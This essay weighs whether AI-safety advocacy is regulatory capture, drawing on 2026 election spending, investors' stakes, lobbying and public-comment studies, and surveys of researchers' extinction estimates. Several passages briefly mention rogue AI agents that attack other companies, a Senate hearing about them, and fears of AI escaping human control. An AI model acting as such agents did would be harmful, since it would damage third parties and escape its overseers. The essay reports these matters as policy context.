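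The two networks spent the most on the June Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat, with $21.3 million for or against Bores, who had written New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent between $13 million and $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher despite the larger spending on his side, but he had other disadvantages in a crowded district, and the result is weak evidence about AI alone. He later told Sledge that the spending had drawn more attention to the issue.

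By mid-March, American Mission accounted for more than three-quarters of AI committees' spending on Texas congressional races, and Public First's affiliates accounted for the rest, The Texas Tribune (2026) reports. Representative Valerie Foushee narrowly won her North Carolina primary with at least $1.6 million from a Public First committee. A CNBC article on the website of Ted Lieu's office reports that by July, Leading the Future had backed 25 primary winners and one loser, with two contests to come. It also reports that all of Public First's candidates except Bores had won.

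Both networks limited their spending in the autumn. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, mostly in safe seats, while holding $34 million in cash. The exception was the South Carolina Senate race, where its committees spent between $4.1 million and $5.2 million on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. They also backed two losing Republican House candidates, Aaron Flint in Montana and Lori Buckhout in North Carolina.

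Public First did better with Democrats. Wiener won his House race, as did Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Several Republicans it supported lost. Leading the Future had a higher success rate than Public First, 85 percent to 59, mostly because it preferred candidates who were likely to win anyway.

Both networks spent much less than some other donors. NDTV Profit puts Elon Musk's election spending at more than $445 million and Fairshake's at $166 million. Fairshake is the cryptocurrency committee that Leading the Future modelled itself on. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in all, mainly to Republicans. Less than half of that went to Leading the Future. The rest bought goodwill with politicians who also decide AI policy, but no count of AI spending includes it.

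### What the accusers own

Andreessen's firm accuses leading AI labs of wanting protection, but it owns shares in several of them. It has invested in OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI, the French lab Mistral, Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence. Andreessen has also sat on Meta's board since 2008.

The firm's financial interest could lead it to support or oppose regulation. If licensing kept newcomers out, its shares in OpenAI and xAI might rise in value while its shares in their challengers fell. But nearly all its shares would lose value if a law slowed the whole industry, exposed developers to lawsuits or let officials suspend a model. An investor with shares across the industry therefore has a strong reason to oppose such laws.

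The partners also stand to gain personally. Venture capitalists typically keep about 20 percent of a fund's profit, so a $1 billion gain might bring a firm's partners $200 million. Moskovitz and Tuna have put their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit and cannot spend the gain on themselves. If a personal stake is a reason to distrust a speaker, that reason applies more to Andreessen than to Moskovitz.

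In November 2025 the New York Times reported that David Sacks had kept investments in 449 companies with ties to AI, directly or through his firm, while advising the White House. Sacks disputed the article, and the White House had given him ethics waivers. Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start an AI company, and Andrew Ng runs a fund that builds AI start-ups.

The critics' financial interests don't make their arguments false. Ng's comparison with hair-braiding licences would be just as strong or weak if he owned nothing. But the critics ask the public to distrust advocates because of who funds them, and rarely mention their own financial interests.

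### When capture leaves a rule out

Capture can also leave the public with too little regulation, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. AI policy specialists seem to worry about this more than about barriers to entry. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande asked 17 experts on American AI policy what outcomes would count as capture, which companies were influencing policy and how. The experts mainly feared no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others.

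The authors then counted the interviews in which experts named each channel of influence:

| Channel | Interviews, of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: deciding which problems officials think about | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture, for example by funding research | 10 |
| Managing the information that officials receive | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

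These numbers show how often experts mentioned a channel, not how well it works. Seventeen people are too few to represent the field, and an expert who spends her time with lobbyists may overrate their influence. The study is more useful as a list of places to look for influence. Lobbying reports and election filings cover only part of the second channel, so the best-documented money may not be the most influential.

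Donors can also use several of the channels. Open Philanthropy paid for research centres, and Tarbell pays for journalists. Raji and Venkatasubramanian's complaint that talk of extinction distracts Congress is about agenda-setting. The authors propose more technical expertise in government, more transparency and independent funding for AI research. The last proposal is awkward because philanthropists are an obvious source of money independent of the companies, and the accusers object to those same philanthropists.

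### What reaches regulators in writing

Federal agencies usually have to invite and consider public comments on proposed rules. A company could use this stage to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can check, which the law professor Wendy Wagner calls information capture. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of it in comments on AI.

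The researchers chose 40 dockets, the public files in which agencies collect comments, from ten federal agencies. Each concerned AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. They gathered 13,698 comments and removed duplicates, mass mailings and comments shorter than two pages, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited and checked its work against documents they had marked by hand.

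In comments of equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than every group except individuals. Universities, civil society organisations, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Businesses relied mostly on websites, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited laws and government documents much more than their members did, so companies may leave the legal argument to them.

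Of 779 commenters, 56 percent cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them produced 55 percent of all the self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society organisations and ten were businesses. Business commenters who cited themselves were more likely to cite papers that had not been peer reviewed, although the researchers say this result needs further study.

Tran and colleagues conclude that the evidence gives little support to the idea that companies capture agencies through public comments alone. That is fair, but they also describe civil society groups as "honest brokers" because they cite many kinds of source, and a group can cite varied sources that all support the same position. The study also does not separate safety groups from other civil society groups or say who funds them. People who allege capture could even cite the study, since donor-funded groups that supply regulators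 with most of the evidence would have the kind of influence RAND had over Biden's order.

The study cannot show whether any of these comments changed a rule, because many of the 40 proceedings never led to one. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's research on 854 federal rules from other fields, which found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the comment had not changed the binding text. Other studies they review find that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, although in AI businesses submit less evidence. Companies can also use private meetings, congressional testimony and the press, which leave no citations to count.

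### Does the money predict the law?

Political scientists have found a weak connection between spending and policy outcomes in other fields. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington over four years. The side with more resources won only slightly more often than chance, and on most issues policy did not change. Money mattered less than whether a group was defending the existing policy or trying to change it.

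AI law has followed a similar pattern. In 2024 OpenAI, Google, Meta and a16z opposed SB 1047, and Newsom vetoed it. By then IBM and Meta were also leading a loose campaign in Washington against strict federal rules, with support from Nvidia, a16z and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. After months of talks with IBM and its allies, Obernolte called licensing "the wrong path" and said his colleagues had become more realistic about AI's dangers. The campaign may have changed some minds, but licensing had never come close to passing.

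In 2025, many of the same companies twice failed to get Congress to override state laws. California, New York and Illinois still passed safety laws, though the first two were weaker than safety groups had wanted. New York's RAISE Act remains law despite Bores's defeat. Industry spending has coincided with weaker bills more often than with laws the industry asked for. Safety groups have won disclosure rules but no federal statute.

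Winning candidates do not always support the policies their backers want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then backed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the Democrats it helped most, has called for federal guardrails. Voters also limit what politicians can do for their backers. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good, and Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collective, a progressive group, thinks members of Congress now fear voters more than they fear pro-AI spending.

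Public opinion may not be enough to pass a federal law, however. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Democrats will control both houses in January, but they will still need Republican votes to reach 60, and the president's signature. Forty-one senators can block a bill, including one for federal preemption.

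## Is the fear of catastrophe sincere, and does sincerity answer the charge?

David Sacks said Anthropic's capture strategy was based on fear-mongering, and Andrew Ng said large companies were creating the fear of extinction. Both claims are true only if someone is frightening the public on purpose. In October 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried to refute them in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He describes three suspicions: that the labs talk about danger to make their products look powerful, that they want to distract people from the harm AI already does, and that they want rules only big, well-connected companies can satisfy. He calls all three clearly false. He argues that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that a plot like this would be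 "incredibly dumb".

Alexander is not neutral, but anyone can check his evidence. He helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI may wipe out humanity, with Daniel Kokotajlo, whom he cites as one of the independent experts.

### Researchers outside the labs

Alexander relies most on a survey by AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace. Her team emailed 19,874 people who had published in 2023 in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 2,052 replied, about 10 percent, and that the team analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Respondents answered in December 2024, but the results did not come out until September 2026.

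Each respondent saw one of three versions of the main question. The broadest was how likely future AI advances were to end in "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another was how likely the same outcome was if humans could not control advanced AI, and the last limited the period to 100 years. Across the three versions, 51 percent of 1,489 respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, which narrowly supports Alexander's "over half", and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

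The question covers more than extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace concedes that respondents may have put only a small part of their probability on everyone dying, since some wrote in other disasters. The answers are also rough guesses. In the 2023 round, the median was 10 percent for a catastrophe through loss of control but 5 percent for a catastrophe from AI of any kind, even though the second category includes the first. Different people answered the two versions, so the inconsistency is between groups rather than within any one person's answers. The 2024 respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not give even odds that every occupation would be automated until 2098.

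With a response rate of only 10 percent, worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. If they were twice as likely to, about 34 percent of the people invited, rather than 51 percent, would put the chance at 10 percent or more, which is still a lot. Grace gives reasons to think the bias is smaller than that. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5 percent median as everyone else. But these checks come from the 2023 round, when 15 percent replied, and may not hold for 2024. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may attract people who are optimistic about the field, which could bias the results the other way.

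AI Impacts, which produced the movement's favourite statistic, has also taken money from Open Philanthropy, one of the movement's main donors. Grace says that funding for such work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please a funder, and that much of the survey's money goes on paying respondents $50 each so that unconcerned people answer too. This is a fair reply, and the wording and responses are open to inspection, so a critic with different funders could repeat the survey.

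The survey supports a narrower conclusion than Alexander's. Portfolio reports that staff at the leading labs are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less. That makes the respondents more independent, but it also means the survey cannot show that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders. Nor does it show that researchers want the rules that safety groups propose. The survey asked what pace of AI progress would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years, and 34 percent chose a faster pace, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one. Opinion may have changed since then, as Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

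Alexander adds well-known researchers to the survey evidence. In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton put the danger at between 10 and 50 percent and Yoshua Bengio turned to activism. Alexander says neither was affiliated with a major AI company, which is wrong about Hinton, who had worked at Google for a decade and resigned so that he could speak freely. He also mentions that Yann LeCun, who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. But LeCun dismissed the danger for years before founding the company, and if a long-held opinion counts as sincere for Amodei, it should count for LeCun too.

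### Worried before they had companies

Alexander's evidence on Amodei is better. In October 2013, two years before OpenAI existed, Amodei debated the risks of superintelligence at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI catastrophe, and the debate was recorded. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped to make them cooperate. He hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body modelled on NATO. According to Hedley, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money.

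Sam Altman also wrote on his blog in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's founding, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. So neither man made up the fear to protect a company.

The 2017 plan is also relevant to the cartel accusation, because it shows that Amodei wanted competing labs to coordinate nine years before he published "We Must Pace the Frontier", when he had no company of his own to protect. His critics can reply that a scheme he once favoured on principle would now also preserve Anthropic's lead. The plan is evidence of where his idea came from, but not of how he would weigh a rule that was good for safety and bad for Anthropic.

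### Would the plot pay?

If the labs frightened people to get friendly rules, the tactic was working badly in the autumn of 2026. Mowshowitz reports that California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and that a legal nonprofit sued the company. He also reprints one observer's account of a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents. The observer thought every senator present wanted much harsher liability for developers, and one senator had asked whether to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Such a ban could threaten Anthropic's core plan, which depends on using AI to improve AI.

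But Alexander's argument shows only that the strategy would be foolish now. Companies do adopt foolish strategies, and this one might have looked clever in May 2023, when senators were thanking Altman for asking to be regulated. LeCun's version of the charge doesn't depend on a plan, since a company can take advantage of a fear it did nothing to create.

Fear of catastrophe can also benefit a lab without any regulation. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls the doomsday arguments science fiction. He says in CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) that they tempt the labs because they help to recruit "certain types of folks". This is plausible, because people who think AI is the most important problem in the world will want to work on it. But this only works if the recruits believe the warnings,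 and a hiring advantage is not regulatory capture.

### What lab employees can say

Mowshowitz argues that talk of extinction is not a marketing campaign by the labs, because a company that wanted to spread fear would let its worried employees speak. He says current employees mostly keep quiet about extinction because of cultural pressure, and sometimes because they lack permission, especially at Anthropic. The most worried people therefore resign so they can talk about it.

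The evidence partly supports him. Palisade Research, a safety group, interviewed 22 current and former lab employees and had published 12 of the interviews when SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* described them. The only interviewee from Anthropic, Jeffrey Ladish, had already left the company. Palisade admits that the sample is unrepresentative, because it approached people through its own contacts and safety teams were over-represented. When Jacob Coxon resigned, he wrote that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt". In the post, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, he added that many executives soften their language in the press to sound sensible, though he hears the same people express fear in private.

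Other employees speak openly. Evan Hubinger still worked at Anthropic when he publicly backed Coxon's warning, according to L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more in his Palisade interview, and called that figure absurdly high. About 1,300 lab employees signed "Pacing the Frontier". So Mowshowitz goes too far when he says the labs are censoring their employees, although some labs may well discourage them from speaking frankly.

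Companies also have ordinary reasons to restrict what staff say, such as protecting secrets or, in Anthropic's case, preparing to sell shares. Even a company that wanted to spread fear would want to choose the words. An executive's warning that AI is dangerous and that careful people should build it serves a lab much better than Coxon's message that the careful people were gambling with everyone's lives. The resignations are still strong evidence that the people who resigned are sincere. Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. The resignations are weaker evidence about the people who stayed. Mary Phuong, who works at DeepMind, invited viewers of her Palisade interview to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

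### Who paid for the experts?

The critics' better answer is that donors paid for much of the field that produces the experts. Kokotajlo and Paul Christiano, both on Alexander's list of people who left the labs, later ran nonprofits that depend on donations. Christiano has also served on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, so he is a questionable example of an outsider. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

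The concern appeared before the donors' money, which suggests that donors did not create it. In AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, the median researcher already put a 5 percent chance on an extremely bad outcome. That was before Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI and three years before it started CSET. Hinton and Bengio were famous and did not need grants. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 with money from Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, among others, but he had been warning of catastrophe for two years by then.

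The money has probably had more effect on which researchers can work on policy full time than on what they believe. If two professors both put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent, the one who wants new laws can get a salary, an office near Congress and an assistant, while the one who thinks the current pace is about right goes back to her laboratory. Donors can make the first professor much easier for a Senate aide to find without changing anybody's mind.

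People can also come to profit from their beliefs. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist leader carried by Hindustan Times, observes that effective altruists helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic because they thought people who understood the danger of the technology should control it. They probably sped it up by founding competing labs. The Economist worries most that many of them now think only they can be trusted with it. Some members of the movement share that worry. In the discussion of Akash's post *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, one participant wrote that the AI safety community had created the race to build advanced AI, and another called the movement's ties to the industry "all-too-close".

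The New Republic argues more harshly that effective altruism gives rich people moral permission to make a fortune by treating it as a step towards doing good, though it allows that this isn't true of everyone in the movement. Its main example is Sam Bankman-Fried, whose case shows how badly people can judge themselves. But he was a cryptocurrency trader who committed fraud, and his conduct is little evidence of whether AI is dangerous.

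A person can be right about a danger and still be biased about the remedy. Amodei has feared superintelligence since at least 2013, but his opinion that a safety-minded company should build it first now coincides with his having a fortune worth billions. If self-interest has influenced him, it should show more in what he proposes to do about the danger than in how dangerous he says it is. Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause on its own and its October draft bill are therefore better places to look for it than his statements about extinction.

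### Why sincere people can still serve a lab

In Yandle's account, Baptists sincerely opposed Sunday drinking, and bootleggers still profited from the bans on Sunday sales. The think tank R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, which concedes that they are sincere. Alexander's reply to people who call the advocates liars therefore doesn't answer R Street's argument.

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued in *AI & Society* in 2025 that AI safety regulation is particularly vulnerable to capture. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the paper, he thinks powerful incumbents can exploit safety rules for economic or political advantage, and he describes the harms and injustices that would follow. This could happen even if everyone's fear is sincere. Officials who believe in the danger could still let the labs write their agency's tests, because few other people know how, and the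 labs could choose tests they already pass.

Metcalf's claim is about a tendency, so it is a reason to examine a law closely before passing it, but it can't show that SB 53 or the RAISE Act is captured. It also gives safety groups their own reason to worry, since a captured safety agency might approve a dangerous model. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI, complained in the comments on *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, a LessWrong post, that he had seen little writing by advocates on how capture could defeat their own purpose. Others in AI policy say they have thought about it a good deal.

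Anthropic's October draft had loose rules for evaluators, so a lab that sincerely feared catastrophe might still have ended up, under its own bill, with an evaluator that told it what it wanted to hear.

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that techniques companies present as protecting privacy, fairness or safety also work as "mechanisms of legal influence" against regulation. These techniques include encryption, synthetic data, evaluation frameworks and alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developers intend. If a law limits what companies may do with personal data, for example, a company might train its model on synthetic data, which consists of artificial records generated from real ones. The records may protect people's privacy, but they may also let the company argue that the law no longer applies, even if the engineer who built the system sincerely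 wanted to protect privacy.

Sacks thinks talk of safety brings too many rules, whereas Yew and Judge think it can help companies avoid them. The Illinois law's acceptance of the labs' existing reports is a mild example of what Yew and Judge have in mind. It saves duplicated work and lets the labs largely set the standard for what a report should contain. To show that such a technique had captured a regulator, a critic would need a case in which officials dropped or weakened a rule because of it.

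AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes the labs' conduct in 2024 in similar terms. The US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with labs on safety research that year, which AI Now takes as a sign that officials had accepted the industry's lead. Much of the industry also fought SB 1047, so the labs' enthusiasm for safety research did not extend to a bill that would have made them liable.

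### When officials hear from one circle

One version of the charge doesn't require anyone to lie or profit. In it, a donor pays for a student's training, then for the think tank that hires her, and then for the fellowship that places her in a Senate office. When the senator needs a witness, the fellow suggests people she knows and respects. Everyone involved may be honest and competent, but the senator could mistake the agreement of a small circle for the agreement of experts in general.

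Three of the five witnesses at the Senate hearing on rogue agents were METR's president, the head of Apollo Research, and Kokotajlo. The other two were experts in law and cybersecurity. A hearing about AI agents that attack other companies would naturally call people who study such agents, so the witness list alone proves nothing. If the same circle supplied three-fifths of the witnesses at every hearing on AI, including those on chip exports or jobs, that would be stronger evidence of capture.

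Other evidence could show whether the circle narrows what officials hear:

- Researchers could compare what officials were told with what the wider field believes. In late 2024, AI researchers were evenly divided over the pace of progress. An official whose briefings that winter said experts agreed on slowing down had heard a selection.
- They could compare congressional offices that hosted a fellow with similar offices that wanted one and didn't get one, looking at the bills that each supported before and after.
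- They could check whether donor-funded groups keep people who come to think the danger is small. If such people regularly lose their grants or jobs, the funding is filtering opinions.

None of the press investigations since 2023 made these comparisons. They did find, at Horizon and RAND, that members of the circle were present when officials made decisions.

Some evidence suggests that the circle is not narrow. Yew and Judge both list an affiliation with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy helped to found in 2016 with about $5.6 million, yet they wrote that companies use AI safety against oversight. Companies can also narrow a debate. Ilias Chalkidis and Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen argue that the AI industry has captured academic research because it has the computing power and hires the talent, and universities follow its choice of subjects.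 Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed raised the same concern.

### Extinction and everyday harms

Deborah Raji and other critics object that talk of extinction distracts lawmakers from the harm AI already does. A donor might still focus on extinction because a one in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, more than most present harms cause. The Economist objects that in such calculations even a small chance of extinction outweighs the needs of people alive today, and that nobody can estimate the inputs reliably.

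AI researchers as a group don't seem to reason this way. In the 2024 survey, 83 percent called the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, 77 percent said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and only 46 percent said the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 researchers, in which 3 percent named existential risk as their main worry. A researcher can think, without contradiction, that catastrophe is possible and that deepfakes are the more pressing problem.

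Published research shows the same order of priorities. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025. The largest safety topics were false information and discrimination, well ahead of malicious uses such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Some present harms do get very little attention. Among about 18,000 papers in 2025, they found ten on harm to people's thinking and mental health, and none on the loss of skills through reliance on AI. But *Brainrot* attributes this to legal requirements, commercial incentives and the difficulty of measuring such harms, and does not mention fear of extinction. It didn't count research on loss of control as a category, so its figures can't show what share of the total that research makes up.

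Legislation since 2023 gives the objection little support. Congress has passed no law on severe AI risks, but in 2025 it passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made by AI. In 2024 Tennessee protected performers against AI copies of their voices, Illinois barred employers from using AI that discriminates, and Colorado passed a broad law, later postponed, against discrimination by automated systems. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 deals much more with hiring, credit and policing than with catastrophe. In California, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risk, in September 2025 and a law on companion chatbots two weeks later.

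Bills on present harms have failed too, but mostly for reasons with no obvious connection to superintelligence. In June 2024, a federal privacy bill lost its section on discrimination, and the House committee in charge then cancelled its vote on the bill because Republican leaders opposed it. In October 2025, Newsom vetoed a bill limiting employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers, saying it burdened businesses that used harmless tools.

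Britain is a better example for the objection. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, not on freedom of speech. This put catastrophic and criminal dangers ahead of another concern within one organisation's budget. But ministers cited national security and crime as their reasons, so the donors' arguments about extinction may have had little to do with the decision.
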